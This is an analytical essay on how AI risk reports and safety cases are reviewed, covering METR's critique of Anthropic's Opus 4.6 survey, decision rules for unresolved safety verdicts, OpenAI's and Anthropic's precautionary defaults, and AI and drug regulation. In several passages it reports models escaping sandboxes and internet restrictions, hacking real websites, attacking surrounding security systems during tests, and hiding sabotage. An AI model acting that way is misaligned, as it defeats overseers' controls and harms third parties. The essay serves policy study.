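The third review concerned one section of Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the activities needed for research in key fields. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for the other fields because it understands that field best, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. The claim about Opus 4.6's abilities depended mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

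For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of how it followed up on the answers, an internal review, and some results from monitoring for signs that research was speeding up.

These details showed that the published survey result was wrong. Anthropic had reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five people whose first answers had suggested otherwise never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR corrected the result to say that 15 people had put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up and one had not given a direct answer. In March METR had also written that all five changed their answers to negative ones, so it apparently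 discovered the error only after seeing more of the survey.

Like thezvi, METR objected that the survey could not rule the ability out. The lowest answer available on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR suggested adding an option below 1 per cent or letting people write in any percentage.

METR treated the small sample as a minor issue and the coarse answer options as a significant one, which seems right. Even if a thousand employees had all ticked the lowest box, Anthropic would have known only that each put the chance between 0 and 50 per cent.

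Some of the wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title named the safety level Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic also followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, and they might have felt more pressure in a conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It rated both problems as minor.

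METR had a more basic doubt about whether employees can answer such questions at all. Running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it sceptical that people accurately judge the effect on their own work. It especially doubted that people who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools.

Two objections would apply even if every employee had answered perfectly. First, Anthropic gave no explicit argument that automation would become dangerous in AI research before it did in other fields, such as biology or cybersecurity. Second, a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. METR pointed out that if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might still become fast enough to create the risks Anthropic was worried about.

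METR was nevertheless persuaded that the risk was very low, mostly by evidence from outside the report. It had its own evaluations of Opus 4.6, and the model had been public for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any relevant science. Anthropic had also privately shared an analysis of how its staff used the model and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material useful but still needed the external evidence. Based on the original report alone, it would "likely disagree" with the conclusion.

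METR's case for the claim is much shorter than the one it criticised, and it also has a gap. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but was "Uncertain" whether this was sufficient to consider the risk low. Evidence that the model cannot replace researchers mainly supports the point they already agree on. Addressing the worry about acceleration requires evidence about the pace of work inside AI companies. METR saw some of this evidence in confidence, so readers cannot judge it. METR also said that it lacked expertise in fields such as biology, although the conclusion it accepted covers research in any domain. METR is probably right about Opus 4.6, but its review does not contain the missing safety case.

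The grades in these reviews can also mislead. METR rates each claim for analytical rigour, adequacy of information and METR's own agreement, which may rest on outside evidence. The first two ratings concern the case and the third concerns the claim, so the scheme is close to a two-part verdict. But METR reserves the grade "critical" for issues severe enough to make it disagree with the conclusion. If outside evidence persuades METR that the conclusion is true, it grades a serious flaw in the argument as only "significant". METR acknowledged that it would probably have graded some issues "critical" without the outside evidence.

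As a result, the main claim received the same three grades in the updated reviews of March and May: significant issues, sufficient information, agree. METR found the evidence inadequate to establish the conclusion in May but not in March, and a reader who saw only the grades would miss this. It would be better for reviewers to grade the argument as though they knew nothing else about the system, and to record the outside evidence separately.

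### Months without an incident

A period without catastrophes after release is, on its own, very weak evidence that they are rare. If a system has run for three months without one, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 12 a year.

But METR was also looking for signs of danger that would appear before a catastrophe, and the absence of such signs is stronger evidence the more likely people would have been to notice them. Opus 4.6 had many users, some of whom would have been eager to automate a scientific field and announce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with this ability would have an 80 per cent chance of producing a credible public report within a few months, while a model without it would have a 2 per cent chance of producing a mistaken one. The chance of no report is then 98 per cent if the model lacks the ability and 20 per cent if it has it.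 If no report appeared, a reviewer who had put the chance that the model had the ability at 5 per cent could lower it to about 1 per cent.

Sabotage is harder to notice, because a model hiding its aims would try to leave no signs, and the harm might come years later through a flaw in some other system. If sabotage had only a 5 per cent chance of producing anything outsiders would notice in the first weeks, then seeing nothing in those weeks would lower a 5 per cent suspicion only to about 4.8 per cent. The quiet weeks therefore support METR's March conclusion, about sabotage, much less than the quiet months support its May conclusion, about capability. METR may have meant mainly that no dramatic new abilities had emerged, which would bear on sabotage indirectly.

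The strength of an argument from the absence of incidents also depends on how thoroughly the developer looks for them. In October 2025 METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents if it wanted such arguments to be convincing. In March it recommended extending the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from 10 per cent coverage to nearly full coverage. Later events supported this advice. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until it carried out a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Before that review, the company could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident.

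### Whether hindsight can vindicate the case

There was no evidence from public use when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6, and METR did not begin its official review of the section on automated research until 6 March, when the model was already public. Before release, the survey and the arguments in the report supported only a verdict of unresolved. METR said in its review that it would probably not have had enough evidence to fully agree. That is more accurate than its remark elsewhere in the review that it would "likely disagree", which could suggest that it would have called the risk high.

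By May, METR had reason to think the risk was very low. This supports the claim Anthropic made in February, but it does not improve Anthropic's case for it. Suppose that 19 out of 20 models at this level of ability are harmless, and a company's survey finds every model harmless. The survey will be right 19 times in 20, but its results won't help anyone distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one. To know whether a method works, we have to know what result it would have given for a dangerous model.

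Anthropic could reply that its staff used Opus 4.6 every day, knew more than a report can ever capture, and turned out to be right. This counts in their favour, and a long record of correct judgments would be good evidence. But Opus 4.6 is only one model, and Anthropic had used the survey to rule out an ability that earlier, much weaker models plainly lacked. The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was also a harder test. METR's review does not apply to it, and thezvi describes it as a jump of several release cycles over Opus 4.6.

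Deployment could test the case properly if the developer made predictions first. METR complained in March that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete. If the company had predicted before release that the model would fail a named set of week-long research projects, users could have proved it wrong. A series of correct predictions would show that Anthropic can tell what its models cannot do.

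A developer can also add later evidence to its case and ask for a new verdict, provided the new verdict has its own date. The claim about Opus 4.6 could then be unresolved in February and shown acceptable in May, if "very low" met the threshold. But the developer cannot use the May verdict to justify the February decision, because it obtained the later evidence by exposing the public to the risk.

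The pilot report avoided most of this difficulty. Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence from the deployment of Opus 4 because it wanted an analysis it could readily apply to later models with similar abilities. A new model has no record of public use when the company decides whether to release it, so an argument that requires such a record cannot support that decision.

### "Very low but not negligible"

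In the pilot report, Anthropic found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, and it used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6. The phrase puts the risk above "negligible" and no higher than "very low", but Anthropic gave no figure for either limit. Many people would call both a one in a million chance and a one in a thousand chance very low, but for a catastrophe that would kill a million people, the first means one expected death and the second means a thousand.

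The phrase has no stated probability range, so METR and Anthropic could have agreed on it with very different probabilities in mind. METR raised a related objection about the evidence, which was that Anthropic had never said, even roughly, how much or what kind of misaligned behaviour would be incompatible with its claim that the model lacked dangerous goals.

The term "risk report" does not imply that the risk is acceptable. Bowman and colleagues chose it to make clear that they were describing the risk as they saw it, not arguing that they had achieved a "specific pre-determined level of risk", as the term "safety case" might imply.

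This name is honest, but it changes what an outside endorsement means. When METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", it agreed with a description of the risk, not with Anthropic's decision to release the model. Someone who thinks no company should impose even a one in a million chance of catastrophe could accept METR's finding in full, and could cite "not negligible" as an admission that there is a risk to justify.

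### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's wording for the risk from misaligned models has changed over time:

| Report | Models | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Current models, including an internal "Model 2" | Low |

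The April wording shows that "very low" covers a range of risk levels, because the risk had risen but the grade had not changed. Readers can at least see from the comparison which way the risk is moving. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic issued a revised version clarifying that its red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. This clarification made the case somewhat weaker, although nobody had learned anything new about the model.

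The change in August was larger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The company thought its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, according to The Next Web, but it chose the higher one because it had become less sure of them. Anthropic was therefore claiming less than its arguments suggested, after claiming more in February than its evidence could establish.

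The detailed argument in the August report is more explicit than before. As thezvi sets it out, Anthropic divides the risk into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that is widespread, and from unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each part is a product:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that nobody prevents

The blogger accepts the arithmetic but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. The arithmetic still makes it easier to see which sub-claim supports which part of the total. Anthropic also states its confidence separately in at least one place, where it calls the expected harm from the context-dependent kind low, but "with less confidence" than it has in its claim about the widespread kind.

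The overall rating again merges the level of risk with Anthropic's confidence in its argument. "Low" could mean that the models have become more dangerous, that Anthropic trusts its argument less, or both. Axios's headline was that Anthropic "sees AI risks rising", which is how most people would read a higher rating. It is sensible to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong, and thezvi would have rated the risk "low" even if every sub-claim had been convincing. But readers need to see both judgments. Anthropic could have written that its arguments point to a very low risk, but that it is treating the risk as low because the incidents showed it might be missing something.

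An outside reviewer might have asked for that sentence. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the authority to request an outside review but, according to thezvi, had not done so for the August report. METR had meanwhile begun making its own assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the participation of all four. This approach lets METR choose its own questions and evidence, but METR is then also making the argument, so someone else would have to judge whether that argument supports its conclusions.

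## Who must prove what, and what happens when nothing is proved

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 while the claim that the model could not cause a catastrophe by automating research was still unresolved. To judge whether that was reasonable, we need a rule for what to do when such a claim is unresolved, and more evidence about the model would not give us that rule.

### Burden, standard and default

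The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is too weak. The standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. The default is what people do when the evidence falls short, such as releasing the system, restricting it or holding it back.

Take the warehouse company again, when its automatic checks had caught all 100 planted faults. That was too few to show that they miss at most 1 per cent, so the verdict was unresolved. What the company does next depends on its default:

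| Verdict | Deploy unless shown unacceptable | Deploy only if shown acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Deploy | Deploy |
| Unresolved | Deploy | Hold back |
| Unacceptable | Hold back | Hold back |

The two defaults differ only when the verdict is unresolved, but many of the important claims about frontier models are unresolved.

Whether a claim is proved also depends on the standard of proof. If the checks catch all of 300 planted faults, the company has shown with 95 per cent confidence that they miss less than 1 per cent. If its rules demand 99 per cent confidence, that result leaves the claim unresolved, and the checks would have to catch all of 459 planted faults to prove it.

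The default also affects how much evidence anyone gathers. A company that may deploy unless someone shows the system unacceptable has little reason to plant another 200 faults, because it already has permission and could lose it if the result is bad. Outside critics would like to see the test but usually can't run it. A company that may deploy only after showing the system acceptable will want to run the test itself. That is a good practical reason to give the developer the burden of proof, since it has the system, records and staff needed for the test. But the developer loses nothing by failing to meet that burden if it may deploy anyway.

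### The break-even rule

The right default depends on what is at stake. Suppose proceeding brings a benefit B, and that there is a loss L if the system proves unacceptable, which has probability p. On average, proceeding is worth B − pL. If holding back is worth nothing, it makes sense to proceed only if:

pL < B, so p < B/L

This assumes that the benefit arrives even if the system proves unacceptable. If a disaster would destroy the benefit too, the limit is B/(B + L), which is almost the same when L is large.

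Suppose the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit. The company should then proceed only if the probability that the system is unacceptable is below 1 in 1,000. A reviewer who is 99 per cent sure that the system is acceptable has not justified proceeding, because the expected loss would still be 10 times the benefit.

When the harm from a system's failure would be only twice the system's benefit, the highest acceptable probability of failure is 1 in 2, and "deploy unless shown unacceptable" is a sensible default. When a system might cause a catastrophe, the limit is so low that an unresolved verdict will nearly always leave the probability of failure above it.

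The break-even probability differs for the developer and the public, because the developer receives much of the benefit while the public bears most of the loss. If the developer in this example had to pay for only a hundredth of the damage, its own break-even probability would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that some expected damage from accidents during training would be acceptable if OpenAI could and did pay for all of it, but that damage with no limit is very different. A developer that uses the break-even rule should therefore count everyone's losses and say whose benefits it has counted.

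### The cost of waiting and the value of another test

Companies seldom have to choose between releasing a system now and never releasing it. Suppose that waiting costs D, and that by the end of the delay the company will have fixed whatever was wrong. Waiting is then worth B − D, and proceeding today is better only if:

p < D/L

If the delay reduces the benefit by 1 per cent and the loss is still 1,000 times the full benefit, the limit falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Going ahead today is therefore much harder to justify when a useful delay would sacrifice little of the benefit. If the company learns and fixes nothing in the meantime, it will face the same decision later and will have given up D for no gain.

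Withholding a model can also do harm. A model that finds security flaws might help defenders repair them, and attackers may exploit those flaws while the model is unavailable. If withholding the model causes harm H, the original limit rises to (B + H)/L. If H is four times B, the limit is 1 in 200.

Another test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose p is 1 per cent and L is 1,000B, so the company would otherwise hold back. It can buy a test that wrongly fails one acceptable system in ten, and it will proceed if the system passes. The value of the test depends on how many unacceptable systems it detects:

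| Unacceptable systems detected | Chance that a system that passes is unacceptable | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 450 | Nothing |
| 95% | 1 in 1,800 | 0.39B |
| 99% | 1 in 8,900 | 0.79B |

The least sensitive test provides evidence but cannot change the decision, because the company should hold back whether the system passes or fails. A test must detect at least about 91 per cent of unacceptable systems before a pass could justify proceeding. Few alignment tests can be shown to do this for models that recognise when they are being tested, so developers may gain more from improving their tests than from rerunning existing ones.

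### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When OpenAI or Anthropic cannot rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, the company's default is to add the safeguards it would require if the model had that capability.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability and requires a model at the lower level, High, to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition of that level, which is that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging possibly unsafe requests for expert review. In August OpenAI gave the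 main reasoning model in GPT-5 the same rating, again without definitive evidence.

OpenAI applied this default to cybersecurity in February 2026. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three sets of tests, which measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses, do so consistently, and carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Failing any of them rules out High capability, but passing all three does not prove it, because the simulated networks lack the active defences of a hardened target. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI treated it as High.

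The precautionary default is less cautious than it sounds because it applies only to a model that has already passed every test. A model that falls just short on one is treated as below High. OpenAI had judged that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, lacked the consistency required for High. On the test that OpenAI now associates with consistency, the newer model scored 90 per cent and the older one 87. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. If this test kept the older model below High, OpenAI had weak grounds for ruling the capability out.

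Readers can also mistake the default for a finding. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", although his company had said only that it could not rule this out. He could have written "treated as High", which is short and accurate.

Anthropic did much the same in 2025 when it applied its ASL-3 Standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard is a set of protections against theft of the model and its misuse for weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic had not determined that the model required these protections, but the model did clearly better than its predecessor on key tests, and the company "could not rule out the need". Its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. Anthropic also said that acting early let it develop and refine the protections before they were required.

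In all these cases, the company released the model. The unresolved claim about capability determined only which safeguards the model needed. The decision to release it depends on a second claim, that those safeguards are good enough, and a precautionary label does not support that claim.

### Astra from August to September 2026

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra illustrates both claims. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, the level above High. A model at the Critical level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and began pausing the internal work on Astra that was not yet secure enough.

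By 1 September, more evidence had led OpenAI to believe that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser, combined them to escape its protections and ran commands on the underlying computer. The company had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run four days before 1 September, and it released the model on 3 September.

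A developer can become surer that a model is dangerous and still consistently release it, provided the evidence for the safeguards has improved as well. Some of the evidence for Astra's safeguards did improve. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none.

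It is harder to tell whether this was enough. If refusals were the only barrier and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of getting past them. OpenAI also uses classifiers to detect misuse, watches high-risk accounts more closely, and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It concluded that these measures together "sufficiently" minimised the risk of severe harm, but gave no figure for the remaining risk or for the most it would accept. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI released the model because it had shown that the safeguards were adequate or because nothing had shown that they were inadequate.

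OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much clearer default for a smaller decision. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds that a model has probably broken a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it sets a high standard, a deadline and a default outcome. A strict default makes sense here because a short pause does little harm and can prevent a large loss.

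### What the laws require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the strictest of the three main AI rules. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety and security chapter, a signatory may proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, so it cannot release a model while that question is unresolved. It must first do what is needed to make the risks acceptable, which may include adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and then assess the risks again.

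The signatory makes this determination itself, however, using risk tiers that it has largely defined. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets its duties in Europe and California, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and may deploy it if the risk falls within them. Neither rule covers a case where OpenAI cannot tell whether the risk is acceptable. OpenAI does include safety margins, and says it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. But that precaution concerns what the model can do, not whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could fix this by adding one sentence that commits it not to deploy a model until it has shown that the remaining risk is acceptable.

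California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also describe how they review those assessments and the adequacy of their safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. The act does not prohibit them from deploying a model whose risk is unresolved.

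California's SB 53 requires developers to follow the framework they publish, so it can turn a company's own default into a legal duty. OpenAI's governance framework is also its framework under SB 53. If OpenAI deployed a model after finding that the model's remaining risk was too high, it could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own rule. A company with a vaguer framework would face less risk of a penalty, so the act may discourage clear defaults. Developers can also change their frameworks, as long as they publish the changes and the reasons for them.

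New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. The original RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even then, the state would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, so an unresolved verdict would have allowed deployment. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the prohibition and is close to California's.

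American drug law is an example of a strict default under which a regulator, rather than the developer, decides. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must refuse a new drug if tests show that it is unsafe, if they do not show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. The applicant must also supply substantial evidence that the drug works.

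| Rule | Who supplies the evidence | Who gives the verdict | What an unresolved verdict means |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer | Developer | It may not proceed |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | It may deploy, unless its own framework forbids this |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developer | Developer | Much the same as in California |
| US drug approval | Applicant | FDA | The FDA refuses the drug |

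US drug law used to have a different default. From 1938 a manufacturer had to submit evidence of safety, but its application took effect automatically after a waiting period, initially 60 days, unless the FDA objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the waiting period each time. She was still asking for more evidence when doctors in Europe discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. The manufacturer already had the burden of proof, but the default would have allowed the drug's sale if Kelsey had let the deadline pass. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's approval before sale.

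The comparison between drugs and AI has limits. A drug stays the same after its trials, and researchers can count what happened to the people who took it. A developer may update an AI model every few weeks, and the model's worst effects could reach people who never used it. These differences make safety harder to show and the possible loss larger.

OpenAI does not want a regulator with the FDA's powers over AI. In 2026 it proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, should evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but "not approve or block deployments". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company also called for accountability when developers fail to meet safety obligations. One commentator found it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy, a default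 that the proposal leaves out.

### OpenAI's proposals of September and November 2026

OpenAI has asked for stricter rules on training. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in one of its training runs got past the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding when such training may continue.

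OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers "should be required" to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because models gain complex new behaviour as they become more capable and are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or reactors. The requirement is therefore weaker than the title suggests, since a developer could complete every document without showing whether the run is safe.

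The guidelines partly deal with this in their approval process for training runs. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the documentation, and that each could veto the run. The default is strict if managers use the veto whenever they are in doubt, because the run then needs to convince all of them. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

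All these managers work for the developer, and thezvi would like the board and some technical staff to have vetoes too. He considers the guidelines much better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also quotes Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI wrongly starts from the position that training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. If it is hard to train well under that condition, he considers that the company's problem.

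The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI went further in November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release outside the company. OpenAI says there that it has now introduced safety cases and that its requirements slow down its releases.

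On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed an industry-wide rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would have to show that they can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found this harder as models improve. Altman and Brockman also want to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

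OpenAI's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer and makes stopping the default, but it is much less clear about the standard of proof. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. But the result depends on the text and on how the developer divides it into pieces. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the figures come from its internal code.

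OpenAI also doesn't explain who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. Until someone other than the developer can decide that a demonstration has failed, the proposal amounts to a promise by each company to hold itself to the limits.

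### Whether anyone can prove safety

A developer with the burden of proof must show in its safety case that the system is safe enough, by which Buhl and colleagues mean that it does not pose unacceptable risk. The developer can meet that standard while some risk remains. Some people object that the developer must always lose because nobody can prove a complex system safe, but they would be right only if proof meant certainty.

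A developer that cannot show that its model is safe for everyone may still be able to support a narrower claim, such as that the model is safe for 50 vetted engineers working on computers without internet access. The developer then has permission for that use only, which is fair because it has no evidence about wider use.

For some uses, a developer may be unable to establish even a narrow claim. An extremely capable model, for example, might escape any isolation that the developer can test. In that case, nobody knows how to make the use acceptably safe, and the objection is not a reason to go ahead.

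### Whether a strict default is a ban

A strict default becomes a ban if nobody knows how to satisfy it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes something close to this in the United States in 2026. The government withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears and at first limited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. The essay argues that nobody, including the government, knew what a developer had to show, so the government would refuse every request for a public release until there was a standard. According to thezvi, Florida's attorney general has since asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party has approved its guardrails. Such an order would also block the company without making clear what evidence would be enough.

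The essay criticizes the missing standard more than the strict default. Drug companies face a strict default too, but they can find out in advance which trials the FDA expects. The American freeze was also temporary. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

Staged release makes a strict default easier to accept. Suppose again that a full release could cause a loss of 1,000B. A release to a few vetted testers might bring 5 per cent of the benefit but risk only 0.1 per cent of the loss. The break-even probability would then be 1 in 20, and the company could use what it learned to make the case for the next stage. Similarly, a drug company can usually start a small human trial 30 days after telling the FDA, unless the agency stops it, but it needs approval to sell the drug.

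The calculation depends on the loss shrinking faster than the benefit. This is plausible for misuse, because vetted testers are unlikely to be criminals. It is less plausible for a model that might escape its restrictions, because one copy in one laboratory could be enough to cause the loss. The incident of 20 September happened during training, before the model had any customers. For that kind of risk, the strict default has to apply from training onwards, as OpenAI's guidelines recognise.

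### Whether caution only helps rivals

A company that holds back may lose customers to one that does not, and the public may be no safer. The break-even rule can account for this. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar system, and any disaster the company's system would cause has a 90 per cent chance of being caused by the rival's anyway. Releasing the company's system then adds only a tenth of the expected loss it otherwise would, so the break-even probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

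The reasoning is valid for one company if the 90 per cent figure is right. But if its rival reasons the same way, both will release systems with up to a 1 in 100 chance of being unacceptable, although each would have insisted on 1 in 1,000 without a rival. Each company also has an incentive to believe the other will go ahead.

Both leading developers' policies now allow for this argument. In an early comparison, METR found that all three company policies it covered set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its old policy required it to stop if the verdict on a sufficiently dangerous model was unresolved. It now weighs the risk, the benefits and its rivals' behaviour, so an outsider can no longer predict its decision from the verdict.

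OpenAI's framework has had a similar exception since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful because they prevent OpenAI from acting on a guess about what a rival might do, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

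Two delays in 2026 give some reason to think that caution is not pointless. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it continued to release leading models. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*. Anthropic's policy did not require it to stop for an unresolved verdict. However, both delays were short and both companies were near the front. A company that was falling behind might be unwilling to delay for even six weeks.

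OpenAI proposes common standards so that a careful developer does not fall behind a careless one. It wants these to include "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Shared definitions would help reviewers in different companies reach the same verdict from the same results. But the standards also need a common default for unresolved verdicts, because if two companies agree that a verdict is unresolved and only one stops, the one that stops is still at a disadvantage.

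Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree privately to hold back their products. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, thezvi suggested that Anthropic respond by delaying its own next large models, but not announce or promise the delay, because of the legal concerns. A law that imposed the same default on everyone would avoid this problem. On the day OpenAI published its November proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on risk assessment, independent testing and oversight. Such a law would remove the disadvantage of being careful only if it stated what a developer must do when the assessment and tests are inconclusive.

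## When the developer makes the claim and supplies the evidence

Under most of the AI rules described so far, the developer supplies the evidence and also judges whether the system is acceptable. The developer knows the system best, but it also chooses which tests to run, and it can start selling the system sooner if it judges it acceptable.

### Bias, selection and pressure

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's beliefs and to judge contrary evidence more harshly. An honest developer can suffer from it. When Anthropic surveyed its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, it followed up only with those who gave worrying answers. Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results. Commercial pressure affects people who know all the results but expect trouble if they delay a release.

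A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. A colleague whose job is to argue that the model is unsafe may expose a bias, but managers in a hurry can ignore the argument. A complete log of tests prevents the developer from hiding a failure, but it won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. A reviewer who does not depend on the developer for income can resist pressure, but the developer can still mislead her by showing her only the good results.

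### What a reported pass is worth

Suppose a safe system passes a test suite 90 per cent of the time, and an unsafe system passes it 20 per cent of the time. A pass then favours safety by 4.5 to 1, so a reader who was 50 per cent sure that the system was safe should now be about 82 per cent sure.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent suites of this kind and reports only one that the system passed. All the reader really learns is that the system passed at least one of the five:

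P(at least one pass | safe) = 1 − 0.1^5 ≈ 1

P(at least one pass | unsafe) = 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

The ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1, so the reader should be only 60 per cent sure. A reader who doesn't know about the other four suites will still be 82 per cent sure. If the developer ran ten suites, the ratio would be about 1.1 to 1, and a reported pass would provide almost no evidence.

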